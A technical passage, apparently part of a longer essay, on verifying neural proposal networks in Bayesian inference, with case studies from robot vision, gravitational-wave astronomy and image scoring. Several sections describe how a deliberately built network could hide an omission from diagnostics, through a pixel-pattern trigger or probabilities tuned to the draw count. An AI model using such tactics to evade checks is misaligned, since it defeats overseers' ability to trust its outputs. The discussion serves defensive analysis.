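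*AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) describes a test that works on real data. It estimates the KL divergence, summed in both directions, between the outputs of an inference algorithm and a gold-standard algorithm. In one experiment, an importance sampler used a proposal that missed one of the posterior's two peaks. The evidence estimates suggested that the sampler had nearly converged, but the test detected the missing peak. The gold standard might be a very long run that is too slow for everyday use. If it misses the same peak, the two algorithms agree and the test finds little wrong. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka acknowledge that confidence in a gold standard rests partly on subjective assumptions, and that the test was not yet practical for checking Markov chain Monte Carlo.

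### What the diagnostics can detect

Low effective sample sizes are still informative. *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) cites work by Dax and colleagues on gravitational waves, in which a low ratio of effective to actual draws flagged, among other things, data unlike the network's training data. A network that guesses wildly tends to produce very uneven weights, which lower the effective sample size. The greater danger is a network that guesses well among only some of the explanations, because its weights can be fairly even while it misses the rest.

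Pareto diagnostics fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and estimate its shape parameter k. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), the weights have finite variance when k is below 0.5, and estimates remain usable up to about 0.7 if the largest weights are smoothed, but are unreliable above that. This can reveal a heavy tail if the system has drawn at least a few examples from it, but 1,000 identical weights have no tail to fit. In an example from *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), the posterior has two isolated peaks and the approximation covers only one, yet the weights are constant and k is 0. The paper adds that in practice, with many latents, a missing peak in one of them usually distorts the joint distribution enough to show up in k.

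Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that estimating the variance from the draws is also unreliable, because for any tolerance the test will probably declare success by some sample size that doesn't depend on the problem. They instead propose averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. But they also construct a counterexample to this test, in which the sampler rarely visits one heavy point. The shelf is another counterexample, since its average share over runs of 1,000 draws is about 0.002, well below the threshold.

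Simulation-based calibration tests the system on problems whose answers are known. The tester draws hidden facts from the prior, simulates observations from them, and runs the inference on each observation. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) describes a typical test with 1,000 simulated pairs, in which the tester ranks each true value among 399 samples from the inferred posterior. If the inference is calibrated, every rank is equally likely. The test showed clear overconfidence on one benchmark task. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether an image contains a box, the tester can check that about 80% of the images given a probability of 0.8 do contain one.

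If the shelf system never reported a box, this test would catch it quickly, because half of the simulated scenes contain boxes. But the test averages over the prior. If images like the blurry one make up one in 10,000 of the simulations, a test with 1,000 pairs has only a 10% chance of including one, and a single odd result would barely change the distribution of ranks. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests calibration around the observation actually received. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the steps. The tester draws hidden facts from the approximate posterior, simulates new data from them, and repeats the inference with both the old and the new data. On the shelf, the approximate posterior contains only cans, so every simulated image shows a can, and the system passes if the network keeps omitting boxes.

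### Careless and systematic omission

A proposer may miss explanations because it was trained too briefly or has too little capacity. Training with the posterior first in the divergence discourages such misses. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka expect it to make proposals more variable on problems where the proposer's main heuristic fails, so that they still cover the posterior. However, it discourages misses only weakly in rare cases. Proposing "box" only once in a million draws adds 10.55 to the penalty on the blurry image, but if one training image in 10,000 looks like that, the average penalty rises by only 0.001. Misses caused by short training or low capacity depend partly on chance, so retraining or adding a second network may correct some of them.

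A network that systematically misses an explanation will miss it whenever the same kind of image appears. This can happen without an adversary, because a training objective that puts the proposal distribution first in the divergence barely penalises omissions. The networks in Xu's experiment that reached only two of the eight clusters were trained on such an objective. Repeated runs of such a network will agree with one another while missing the same explanation.

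An adversary can also make the omission hard to find. The network could propose boxes normally except when the image contains a faint pattern of pixels that the program's noise model would almost never produce. Calibration tests would then pass, because their simulated images don't contain the pattern. The adversary doesn't need to set any probability to zero, either. If the system makes N draws, a network that proposes "box" with probability 1/(1,000 × N) has only a 0.1% chance of proposing a box in any of them. Doubling the number of draws only doubles that chance, and an adversary who knows the new number can halve the probability.

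### Mixing in draws from the prior

A simple defence is to take a share α of the candidates from the prior, whatever the network proposes. Candidates then come from

q_α(z|x) = (1 − α) q(z|x) + α p(z).

*Importance sampling squared for Bayesian inference in latent variable models* (2013) credits Hesterberg (1995) with this defensive mixture, and itself used an equal split. Since q_α(z|x) is at least α p(z), no weight can exceed p(x|z)/α. The average squared weight, known as the second moment, has a cap as well:

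Σ s(z)² / q_α(z|x) ≤ Σ s(z)² / (α p(z)) = (1/α) Σ p(z) p(x|z)².

Both sums run over every z. The last sum is the second moment of the weights when a system samples only from the prior, where each weight is p(x|z). The network therefore cannot raise the second moment above 1/α times that value. This holds for any network, even one designed by an adversary who knows α.

On the shelf with α = 0.1, the probability of drawing a box is about 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so 1,000 draws include about 50 boxes. Each box has a weight of 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and each can has a weight of 0.01/0.95 = 0.0105. The total weights are about 40 for boxes and 10 for cans, so the estimated probability of a box is again 0.8, and most runs fall between 0.76 and 0.83. The second moment of the weights drops from 1,600 with the network alone to 0.032, just under the cap of 0.034. The effective sample size is only 78, but this time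 it reflects both explanations.

The defence does little harm if the network is good. By the same argument, the second moment is at most 1/(1 − α) times its value with the network alone, an increase of at most 11% for α = 0.1. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) uses a share of 5% in its case studies. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) proves that mixing a learned proposal with a fixed density that is positive everywhere leaves the estimate unbiased, and bounds its error under further conditions.

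*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) specifies that each weight must use the density of the whole mixture, whichever part produced the candidate. If the system instead divided by the network's own probability for candidates the network produced, a box among them would still have a weight of 40,000.

The cap is only as useful as prior sampling, which is impractical in large problems. Suppose a scene has 30 independent yes-or-no latents, each with a prior probability of one half, and only one combination explains the image. The prior produces that combination about once in a billion (2³⁰) draws. With α = 0.1 and a network that never proposes it, the system finds it about once in ten billion draws. The bound still holds, but the second moment of prior sampling is about a billion times the squared evidence.

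One can instead mix separately for each latent, replacing the network's choice with a prior draw one time in ten. If the network is certain about all 30 latents but wrong about one, the mixture proposes the correct value with probability 0.95 for each of the other 29 and 0.05 for that one. The fully correct combination then turns up about once in 90 draws. With two latents wrong, it turns up about once in 1,700 draws, and with five wrong, about once in 12 million. This gives good protection against an adversary who conceals a single fact, but not against a coherent false account of the whole scene.

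### Other proposers, tempering and longer runs

The argument for the prior works for any trustworthy source of candidates. If a system draws equally from K proposers and one of them covers the posterior well, the mixture's second moment is at most K times that proposer's. One good proposer is enough, even if all the others come from adversaries. This protection fails if every proposer misses the same explanations. Networks with the same training data and design may do so, and the weights won't show it. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) points out that several proposals can sample the same region while the weights look well balanced, and introduces a measure of how many distinct proposals there effectively are. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several neural proposers with a defensive share and a training term that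 pushes them apart, but this separation doesn't guarantee that together they cover every explanation.

According to *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026), neural proposals that generate each candidate from scratch explore separate peaks of a distribution well, but they work only up to somewhere between a hundred and a few thousand dimensions, depending on the distribution.

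Tempering reaches the posterior gradually and doesn't need the network. The system starts with draws from the prior and moves them through intermediate distributions proportional to p(z) p(x|z)^β, raising β from 0 to 1. At each stage it updates their weights and makes Markov chain moves suited to the current distribution. On the shelf, the probability of a box is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.67 at β = 0.5 and 0.8 at β = 1. With 30 latents, tempering can help greatly if a partly correct combination fits the image better than a random one, because the early stages then give it more weight. If only the complete combination improves the fit, the intermediate stages have nothing to guide them, and tempering has little advantage over sampling from the prior.

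Longer Markov chains help if their moves can get from one explanation to another in a reasonable time. With the one-in-a-million proposer, a Metropolis-Hastings chain that starts at "can" stays there for a million steps on average, and its output looks stable throughout. Running many chains from different starting points works better than running one. In a test problem with 256 peaks, *Sequential Likelihood-Free Inference with Neural Proposal* (2020) found that a single chain reached eight of them, while 1,000 chains reached all but 14. The starting points have to come from somewhere other than the suspect network, or the chains may all begin in the same place.

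Another option is to search the model directly for explanations that the network has missed. Xu runs an optimiser from many scattered starting points, estimates how much probability surrounds each peak it finds, and compares this with how often the network proposes explanations there. On the synthetic targets, this estimated the share of probability the network missed to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the compute needed to train the sampler. The method requires derivatives of the score, so it suits continuous latents, such as positions, better than discrete ones, such as whether an object is a can or a box. Its reliability check passed 16 of 60 test configurations, and the estimates for 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01. In the exception, the optimiser had found only four of eight peaks from 32 starting points.

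If one start reaches a peak with probability b, then R starts all miss it with probability (1 − b) to the power R, so a large search can still miss a narrow peak. Xu also proves that no method can rule out such a peak after finitely many finite-precision evaluations of a continuous target, because two targets can look identical at every point examined even though the sampler has missed almost none of one and almost all of the other. If the list of explanations is finite, a system can score them all. Scoring every combination of the 30 yes-or-no latents takes about 18 minutes at a microsecond per score, or 12 days at a millisecond. With 60 latents, it takes more than 36,000 years even at a microsecond per score.

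## Measured results where the likelihood is written by hand

Some working systems score a neural network's guesses with a formula that contains no neural network. People can read the whole formula, so these systems show how the likelihood check performs when the third premise holds. The best-measured examples come from robot vision and gravitational-wave astronomy.

### Rendering a scene and comparing depths

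*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that estimates the pose (position and orientation) of household objects from images that record colour and distance at every pixel. The neural networks it was compared with are now several years old, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but they are detailed enough to show where scoring helped and where it did harm.

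The generative model is a probabilistic program. Each object has a type, a pose and a coarse shape built from small cubes, and objects often rest flat against one another. The system learns the shapes from five synthetic images of each type, using Bayesian inference rather than a network. To score a candidate scene, it renders the distances that the camera should record, then converts the rendered and observed distances into two clouds of points in space. The likelihood is a product over the observed points:

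p(x|z) = Πᵢ [ C/B + ((1 − C)/M) × (nᵢ/V) ].

Here M is the number of rendered points, nᵢ is the number of those within distance r of observed point i, V is the volume of a ball of radius r, and B is the volume of the scene. C is the probability that an observed point is an outlier, which could fall anywhere in the scene. The formula treats any other observed point as a position the camera recorded somewhere within r of a randomly chosen rendered point.

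Suppose the scene has a volume of one cubic metre, with C = 0.1, r = 1 cm and M = 10,000. An observed point with no rendered point nearby contributes a factor of 0.1, and a point with one neighbour contributes 21.6. A stray reading therefore contributes the same factor however far off it is, and it cannot rule out an otherwise good explanation. But the factors multiply, so if a box on the shelf accounts for 100 more points than a can does, its likelihood is about 10²³³ times higher. This near-certainty is justified only if the errors at different points are independent, as the formula assumes.

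In the test on real images, a neural pose estimator called DenseFusion supplied only the starting poses. The system then proposed small shifts of the objects and changes in which object rests on which, and used the Metropolis-Hastings rule to accept or reject them.

The YCB-Video test set has 2,949 images. The table gives the share of images in which the estimated pose was close enough to the true one. Closeness is measured by the average distance from a point on the object in one pose to the nearest point on the object in the other.

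| Object | DenseFusion alone, within 0.5 cm | 3DP3, within 0.5 cm | DenseFusion alone, within 2 cm | 3DP3, within 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Large clamp | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Extra-large clamp | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Tuna can | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Master Chef coffee can | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the 0.5 cm threshold, 3DP3 did better than DenseFusion on 17 of the 21 objects, worse on three and the same on one. Most of the gain disappears at 2 cm, so scoring mainly made roughly correct poses more precise. It did not correct the large clamp's pose in the 21% of images where the error was above 2 cm. The images come from videos of only 12 scenes, so there are far fewer independent tests than images.

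The losses matter for the safety argument because the calculation started from the network's own estimates. The share of good poses for the coffee can fell from 84% to 74%, so in at least a tenth of its 1,006 images the system must have replaced a good pose with a worse one. Either the model scored the worse pose higher, or the search stopped before it had settled. The assumptions about contact may be partly responsible, since a version of 3DP3 without them got 79% for this can. On most other objects, including the bowl and both clamps, those assumptions improved the results.

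A second test used 2,000 synthetic images with unfamiliar viewpoints, stacked objects and partly hidden objects. The system generated its starting guesses without DenseFusion by grouping the observed points into clusters and trying 24 orientations at each cluster, then refined them with a classical alignment algorithm. For a single soup can on a table, it placed 88% within 0.5 cm, compared with 18% for DenseFusion. For partly hidden cracker boxes, it placed 37%, compared with 59% for DenseFusion. These results show what the model and the search can do without a network, so they are no evidence that scoring corrects a network's mistakes.

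3DP3 also ran about 20 times slower than DenseFusion.

### Object types that nothing rescored

The benchmark's rules supplied the number of objects in each image and the type of each. In other settings, 3DP3 can take the types from a trained detector, which returns a single answer from the colour image. The main algorithm then holds the types fixed and scores only poses and contacts.

If a detector misclassified the box on the shelf as a can, this algorithm would compare cans only with other cans, so the reported probability of a can would be 1 however badly it fitted. More draws or a longer chain would not help, because the algorithm would still estimate only where the can is, not what the object is. The outlier term could even hide the mistake by treating the points that a can doesn't explain as outliers.

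Scoring the types would fix this only for types that differ in shape. The likelihood uses distances and ignores colour, so two tins of the same size with different labels get the same score. 3DNEL, a later system, uses a neural network to include colour in the score.

*Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) infers each object's type as well as its pose. It gives every type in a library the same prior probability and scores combinations of type and pose against the depth image. It starts with a coarse grid of possibilities, uses the scores to pick a promising region, and divides that region more finely. It doesn't need a neural proposer, but it still needs the number of objects in advance.

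In one test, a box of crackers partly hid either a hammer or a dumbbell. Bayes3D was as accurate as a neural network while using much less training data, and it stayed accurate when the objects' poses differed slightly from those in the training images. The test used only two possible hidden objects in a synthetic scene, so it's modest evidence about performance in cluttered rooms. It shows that a system can score guesses about an object's type as well as its pose.

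Bayes3D also infers the amount of camera noise and the share of outliers for each image. In a test on very noisy images of 19 objects, it misidentified more of them when the noise was fixed at a low value. To save time, its search compares each observed pixel only with nearby rendered pixels. This shortcut slightly biases the importance weights and means that the computed score can differ from the written formula even though no neural network is involved.

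Learned pose estimators have improved considerably since DenseFusion. The organisers of the BOP Challenge, the competition whose rules the 3DP3 test followed, reported that the best method of 2024 located objects absent from its training data almost as accurately as the best method of 2023 located familiar ones. They also added a task in which the system isn't told which objects are present. 3DP3's gains over DenseFusion are therefore weak evidence that the same score would improve a current network's estimates.

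### Reweighting guesses about black holes

When two black holes merge, they send out gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze space very slightly as they pass. Detectors such as the two run by LIGO in the United States record this as a time series called the strain. From a few seconds of strain, astronomers infer about 15 latents, including the masses and spins of the black holes, their distance and their direction in the sky.

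Physics supplies a formula for the signal, and the likelihood compares the prediction with the data at each frequency f:

log p(x|z) = −2 Δf Σ |x_f − h_f(z)|² / S_f + constant.

Here x_f is the recorded strain at frequency f, h_f(z) is the predicted wave, S_f is the usual noise power, and Δf is the spacing between frequencies. The sum runs over the frequencies and the detectors. A mismatch counts for less at frequencies where the detector is usually noisy. The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed) and stationary, meaning its statistics don't change during the recording.

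Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, used this likelihood to reweight the guesses of a network called DINGO. For an event named GW151012, DINGO's initial answer differed noticeably from that of a standard Markov chain sampler. On a scale where 0 means identical and 0.002 counts as indistinguishable, reweighting reduced the largest difference for any latent from 0.053 to 0.0022. Importance weights therefore corrected the network's errors on real data, but the sampler used the same kind of likelihood, so its agreement with the reweighted answer cannot show that the likelihood was right.

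The study covered 42 events, using two formulas for the predicted wave. The median sample efficiency (effective sample size divided by the number of draws) was 10.9% with one formula and 4.4% with the other. The international collaboration that runs the detectors asks for 5,000 effective samples, which takes about 46,000 draws at 10.9% efficiency and five million at 0.1%.

Later networks have performed similarly. Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, report a median efficiency of 4.2% over 48 events for a network that handles different combinations of detectors. In simulations, its median efficiency fell from 26.9% with one detector to 6.8% with two and 3.3% with three, because more detectors narrow the posterior and make it harder for the network to match. Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026), in *BilbyFlow*, report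 a median efficiency of 7% over 38 events, 29 of which exceeded their 1% target. Getting 10,000 effective samples took between three minutes and 35 hours, depending on the efficiency.

### What low efficiency caught

Dax and colleagues treat a low efficiency as a sign of failure. Detectors are prone to glitches, which are short bursts of noise from causes such as scattered light. When the researchers gave DINGO a recording with a glitch and no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001%. They also adjusted random noise over 400 steps until a version of the network gave almost the same answer as it did for GW150914, the first gravitational wave ever detected. The efficiency was 0.006%, compared with 1.48% when the same version analysed the real signal.

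This attack used misleading data against a network that wasn't built to mislead. The data caused the network to make wrong guesses that matched the likelihood poorly, so the weights became very uneven. As the shelf example showed, a network that leaves out an explanation can still produce even weights, but none of these studies tested a network built to do that.

Dax and colleagues report in their supplement that DINGO occasionally draws far too few samples from part of the posterior. Their claim that the training method ensures the network doesn't miss secondary peaks is therefore too strong for a real network with finite training. When DINGO undersamples in this way and the number of draws is small, the system may underestimate both the evidence and its own error. They recommend checking whether the evidence estimate stabilizes as the number of draws grows. They also repeated the calculation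 for GW151012 with proposals from a standard sampler. The log evidence was −16,412.89, compared with −16,412.88 using DINGO. This is reassuring, although they acknowledge that the two calculations are not fully independent.

Astronomers now use the efficiency to decide when to abandon the network. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026) describes a survey that aimed for at least 3,000 effective samples per event. When reweighting could not provide them, usually because of glitches or low masses, the researchers switched to nested sampling, a slower method that doesn't use a neural network. Switching protects against poor proposals from the network, but if nested sampling uses the same noise model, its results will have the same errors from that model.

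### Noise that the formula does not describe

Cheung, Udall and colleagues (2026) report in *Joint inference for gravitational-wave signal and noise glitch* that noise glitches occur about once a minute. They simulated a black-hole merger that overlapped with a glitch and analysed it with and without a model of the glitch. Including the model widened the 90% interval for one sky coordinate by 286% and the interval for the chirp mass, a combination of the two black holes' masses, by 25%. The ordinary likelihood, which has no glitch model, gave intervals that were too narrow because it counted part of the glitch as information about the black holes.

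Low efficiency sometimes reveals this problem. Dax and colleagues found efficiencies of only 0.1% and 0.4% for GW200129, an event that coincided with a glitch. A glitch may also have affected GW191109, but its efficiency with one of the two wave formulas was 1.7%, above the 1% target that Pinchbeck and colleagues set for their own system. Cheung and colleagues say that, in the worst case, an uncorrected glitch could make the measured alignment of GW191109's spins completely wrong, though they consider a milder effect more likely.

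Pinchbeck and colleagues made a more direct comparison by adding 256 simulated signals to Gaussian noise and 256 to real detector noise. The efficiencies were nearly the same. But in a calibration test with 512 signals in each kind of noise, the posteriors for real noise were slightly overconfident in their tails. The size of this effect is uncertain because the runs averaged only 15 effective samples. The overconfidence is still what one would expect, since efficiency measures how closely the network matches the model's posterior, and a network can closely match a wrong posterior.

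Cheung and colleagues reanalysed the gravitational-wave signal GW200129 to see whether the plane of the orbit wobbled, an effect called precession. They used flexible glitch models with two standard formulas for the wave. One formula gave strong evidence of precession and the other gave much weaker evidence, so a better noise model doesn't necessarily settle whether an orbit precessed. Both likelihoods are explicit, but choosing between them requires physics that the likelihood check doesn't supply.

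Some processing also happens before the check. Analysts commonly deal with a glitch by estimating its shape, subtracting it from the recording and analysing what remains. The likelihood then scores explanations of the edited recording, so the check never scores errors in the subtraction. Cheung and colleagues cite several cases in which leftover glitch power may still have affected the results. Their method instead infers the glitch as another latent, together with the signal. In their tests with scattered-light glitches, this usually increased the running time by no more than half.

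### A mistake in a readable formula

The detector collaboration's *GWTC-4.0* (2025) reports an error in the likelihood used by five standard inference programs. Before comparing a recording with a predicted wave, analysts fade out the recording's ends to avoid artefacts, a step called windowing. The programs incorrectly applied a factor meant to compensate for the power lost in this step, which made the likelihood too narrow. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) shows that the factor biases the results, and that leaving it out gives unbiased posteriors for all but very loud signals.

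The effect was modest. The collaboration's paper on tests of general relativity, *GWTC-4.0* (2026), reports that in one analysis the correction increased the posterior standard deviations by 7% on average. For a roughly normal posterior, this means the sum in the likelihood had been about 14% too large. The collaboration corrected many of its results by reweighting the old samples with the new likelihood, and *GWTC-5.0* (2026) confirms that the analyses of new events used the correct likelihood.

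The error also affected analyses from the first three observing runs, which began in 2015. The formula was short and explicit, which made it possible to find and correct the mistake, but the mistake survived for about a decade even though many physicists had used and inspected these programs.

Kofler and colleagues say that the 2022 study by Dax and colleagues mishandled the same factor, probably lowering its efficiencies. If so, the diagnostic responded to the mistake, but a moderately low efficiency does not show whether the network or the likelihood is at fault. Calibration tests were more useful here because they compared the posteriors with known answers, and they later confirmed both the error and the correction.

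### Particle collisions and the limits of these examples

In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in the Quest for Physics Beyond the Standard Model*, Baydin and colleagues (2019) used a much larger generative model, an existing simulator of particle collisions. They connected it to a probabilistic programming system that could record and control the simulator's random numbers, so physicists didn't have to rewrite the simulator. To study the decay of the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron, they used inference compilation, which took a fraction of the computing time of a Markov chain method. The work shows that the approach can handle a large, established simulator, but agreement between two inference methods doesn't test the simulator against a real detector.

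These problems are unusually well suited to a handwritten likelihood. Geometry determines how a rigid object looks to a depth camera, and general relativity predicts the wave from two merging black holes. The sensors have known properties, and astronomers can estimate the typical noise from recordings made just before or after an event. Two of the three cases also have few latents, with six numbers for the pose of each object and about 15 for a merger. Even in those two cases, efficiencies of a few per cent are common. The particle simulator makes many more random choices, but physicists had already spent years writing down how those choices produce the data.

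Using depth observations also makes the task easier. The likelihood can ignore labels, lighting and surface texture because the system only has to find the object's pose. Judging from an image whether a can on a shop shelf is past its sell-by date would depend on those details. To score an answer, someone would have to model the printing on the can or use a neural network for that part.

Also, none of the networks in these studies was designed to mislead. Their errors came from limited training, limited capacity or unfamiliar data, and the scoring corrected many of them. The results support using a likelihood check against ordinary network error in problems with good physical models. They are much weaker evidence that the check works against a network whose designer knows the likelihood, the number of draws and the efficiency threshold, and uses that knowledge to choose what the network omits.

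## Whether images can be scored without a learned component

The third premise is that people can read the rule that scores the explanations. For an ordinary photograph, the simplest readable rule compares the rendered picture with the received one pixel by pixel, as the `observe` line of the shelf program does. If every pixel has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the score is

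log p(x|z) = −Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ(z))² / (2σ²) + constant,

where xᵢ is the received brightness of pixel i and rᵢ(z) is the brightness that the program renders for explanation z. The result is in nats, the units of natural logarithms. Losing one nat makes an explanation about 2.7 times less likely.

In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and σ of 0.01, suppose one explanation includes the right object but renders everything 0.02 too bright. This error lowers the log-likelihood by 0.02²/(2 × 0.01²) = 2 nats per pixel, or 20,000 nats for the whole image. Another explanation has the right lighting but omits an object that covers 10 by 10 pixels and differs from the background by 0.1. This omission lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats for each of those 100 pixels, or 5,000 nats in total. The program therefore scores the explanation without the object higher, by a factor of e to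 the power 15,000.

Assuming more noise doesn't help, because both costs shrink by the same factor. At σ = 0.1 they are 200 and 50 nats, still a ratio of four to one. Extra detail can even make a correct explanation score worse. Suppose the object has a 100-pixel label with one-pixel stripes that alternate between two brightness levels 0.1 apart. If the program draws the stripes correctly but one pixel too far left, every pixel is wrong by 0.1, which costs 5,000 nats at σ = 0.01. A plain patch halfway between the two levels is wrong by only 0.05 at each pixel and costs 1,250.

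A programmer can fix the brightness problem without a neural network by making overall brightness a latent variable. If its prior is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05, a brightness error of 0.02 lowers the score by 0.08 nats instead of 20,000, while the missing object still lowers it by about 4,950. This variable covers only uniform changes, so shadows, reflections and printed surfaces need their own latent variables, which the system must also infer.

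### Handwritten tolerance and better sensors

*Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs* (Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2013) infers the tolerance along with the content of the image. Its program for reading distorted text has latents for the letters, the blur on each letter, the blur on the whole picture and the amount of pixel noise. With plenty of blur, a letter in roughly the right place matches fairly well, and inference can reduce the blur as the letters settle. Without the blur and noise latents, inference got stuck on wrong readings. Blur would also help with the striped label, because it averages the stripes into grey.

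The program identified 70.6% of the characters in a collection of more than 40 Captchas, compared with 37.7% for Tesseract, a general text-recognition program that wasn't designed for Captchas. It used no neural network, and its probabilistic code is under 20 lines long, not counting the renderer. This is good evidence that a readable score can work on some real images, although these images contain only letters and clutter.

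However, the score isn't strictly the probability of the received picture. The program also blurs that picture, by an amount that is itself a latent variable. Enough blur makes any two pictures look alike, and the formula has no term to compensate for this. Only a prior favouring light blur counteracts the effect. Mansinghka and colleagues describe their method as a variant of approximate Bayesian computation, which accepts approximate matches instead of calculating an exact likelihood.

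Their second program finds roads in pictures from a car. It renders a map that assigns each pixel to the lane, the rest of the road, or the ground to the left or right. It then checks how common each pixel's colour is in its assigned region, using 20 groups of colours taken from one training picture. The colour frequencies are a learned component, but they are just 80 numbers that anyone can print and inspect, so a score that is partly learned from data can still be readable. With the colours alone, the lane classifications were very inaccurate, so the handwritten road geometry was essential.

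Changing the sensor can also keep the score readable, as using a depth camera did for 3DP3, but the observation then leaves out anything visible only in colour.

### Comparing learned features

Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues (2015), in *Picture*, describe a probabilistic programming language that avoids the need for photorealistic rendering. Its "representation layer" converts both the received and the rendered picture into features, which may be contours or the internal activations of a neural network. If ν stands for this conversion and τ for the tolerance, a Gaussian comparison gives

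log score = −‖ν(x) − ν(render(z))‖² / (2τ²) + constant.

The published program for reconstructing faces in 3D has two `observe` lines. One compares pixels, and the other compares features from a late layer of a network trained to classify photographs. The features are calculated from the same pixels, so multiplying the two scores treats them as independent evidence and counts the picture twice. How much each score counts depends on the tolerances the programmer chose.

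Two pictures with the same features get the same feature score, however different they look. If the features respond mainly to printed labels, a box with a can's label scores much like a can, and a reader can't see this in the program's text.

The paper shows reconstructions of faces but gives no error rates for them. Another program estimates body poses by comparing contours from a trained edge detector. On about 50 images, it located body parts more accurately on average than an earlier pose detector. Most of its failures involved the arms, and Kulkarni and colleagues attribute them to noisy features there. The learned part of the score was thus a main source of the remaining errors.

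### A depth formula with a colour network

Zhou, Gothoskar and colleagues (2023), in *3D Neural Embedding Likelihood*, kept the structure of 3DP3's depth formula and added colour. Their system, 3DNEL, borrows two trained networks from a pose estimator called SurfEMB. One network gives each pixel an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each type of object. The other gives an embedding to each point on an object's surface. A large dot product between the two embeddings suggests that the pixel shows that point, and the system converts the dot products into probabilities. Writing eᵢⱼ for the probability that pixel i shows surface point j, the score is proportional to

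Πᵢ [ C/B + ((1 − C)/(M × V)) × Σⱼ eᵢⱼ ].

The other symbols mean the same as in 3DP3's formula. The sum covers the rendered points within r of observed point i. In 3DP3 each of these neighbours counted as 1, and here each counts as eᵢⱼ.

This lets the system distinguish two cans of the same size with different labels. With the earlier numbers (C = 0.1, a scene of one cubic metre, M = 10,000 and r = 1 cm), suppose each observed point has one rendered neighbour, and the network gives that neighbour a probability of 0.5 for the right can and 0.001 for the wrong one. The right can contributes a factor of 10.8 per pixel and the wrong one 0.12, so over 100 pixels the right can scores about 10¹⁹⁵ times higher. That whole difference comes from the network, so if the network swapped the two labels, the wrong can would score higher by the same factor.

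Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the score isn't properly normalised, because the embedding of a pixel depends on the whole image. A true likelihood must sum to 1 over all possible images for any given scene. The system can still rank poses for one image, but the sum over poses is no longer the probability of the image (the evidence), so checks based on it lose their usual meaning.

The test set was again YCB-Video. The table shows average recall, which is the share of poses whose error is within a given limit, averaged over a set of limits and three error measures.

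| System | Average recall |
|---|---|
| SurfEMB | 80.0% |
| 3DNEL's search, starting from SurfEMB's estimates | 82.7% |
| 3DNEL with its own starting guesses | 84.9% |
| 3DNEL without colour in the score | 61.6% |
| 3DNEL without depth in the score | 50.9% |

Removing the colour network from the score lowers performance by 23 percentage points, which is a rough estimate of the loss from making the score fully readable on this benchmark. The comparison that starts from SurfEMB's estimates is the closest to checking a network's guesses, and it showed a gain of 2.7 points. SurfEMB makes little use of depth, so part of that gain may come from the extra depth data rather than from better scoring. Without depth, the explicit score did far worse than SurfEMB.

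3DNEL made fewer than half as many large errors as SurfEMB. It did better in eight of the 12 scenes and worse in three, in one of which it reached 71.9% against SurfEMB's 77.6%. GDRNPP, a competing system that Zhou and colleagues describe as extensively tuned, reached 90.6%. 3DNEL's figures come from a search that moves to a new pose only if the score improves. The search returns one high-scoring explanation, so the convergence results for importance sampling and Metropolis-Hastings don't apply.

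### One network for guessing and scoring

3DNEL generates its candidate poses from the same embeddings that it uses to score them. Picture's face program also uses the same network layer for proposing and scoring. It simulates about 100,000 faces, uses that layer to find those most like the input image, and proposes variations on them.

Sharing features saves work, and the calculation still targets the posterior of the model as written. But an error in the features now affects both the guess and the score. Suppose a feature network misreads 5% of box images as cans. If the proposer and the score both use it, the system proposes cans for those images and scores that guess highly, so the error rate stays near 5%. If they used separate networks that each misread 5% of box images independently, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of them.

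A learned score also makes the diagnostics less reliable. In the gravitational-wave studies, a low effective sample size revealed many bad guesses because the guesses disagreed with a separate formula. If the proposer and the score share an error, the weights can be nearly even, and the effective sample size can be high even though the guesses are wrong.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar problem for perception systems that predict their own sensor data. If such a system cannot detect white trucks against clouds, it leaves the truck out of its model of the road and predicts no truck. The sensor reports then match its prediction until the car hits the truck.

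Picture's body-pose program scores contours and takes its proposals from a separate pose detector, so scoring and proposing don't share a network. Even separate networks may fail on the same images, however. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, and that no feasible amount of testing can establish that failures are independent. The 0.25% in the example is therefore optimistic.

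### Neural renderers

A network, such as a neural radiance field, can also replace the `render` function. A neural radiance field is trained on photographs of one scene and can then produce realistic pictures of it from new camera positions. *Multi-Agent Pose Uncertainty* (2025) describes systems that locate a camera by adjusting its assumed position until the network's picture matches the received one pixel by pixel. People can read the code that compares the two pictures, but not how the network produced its picture.

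A realistic renderer reduces the pixel problem as long as the lighting resembles that in the training photographs. If the lighting changes and the renderer has no latent variable for it, a uniform error of 0.02 lowers the score as much as before.

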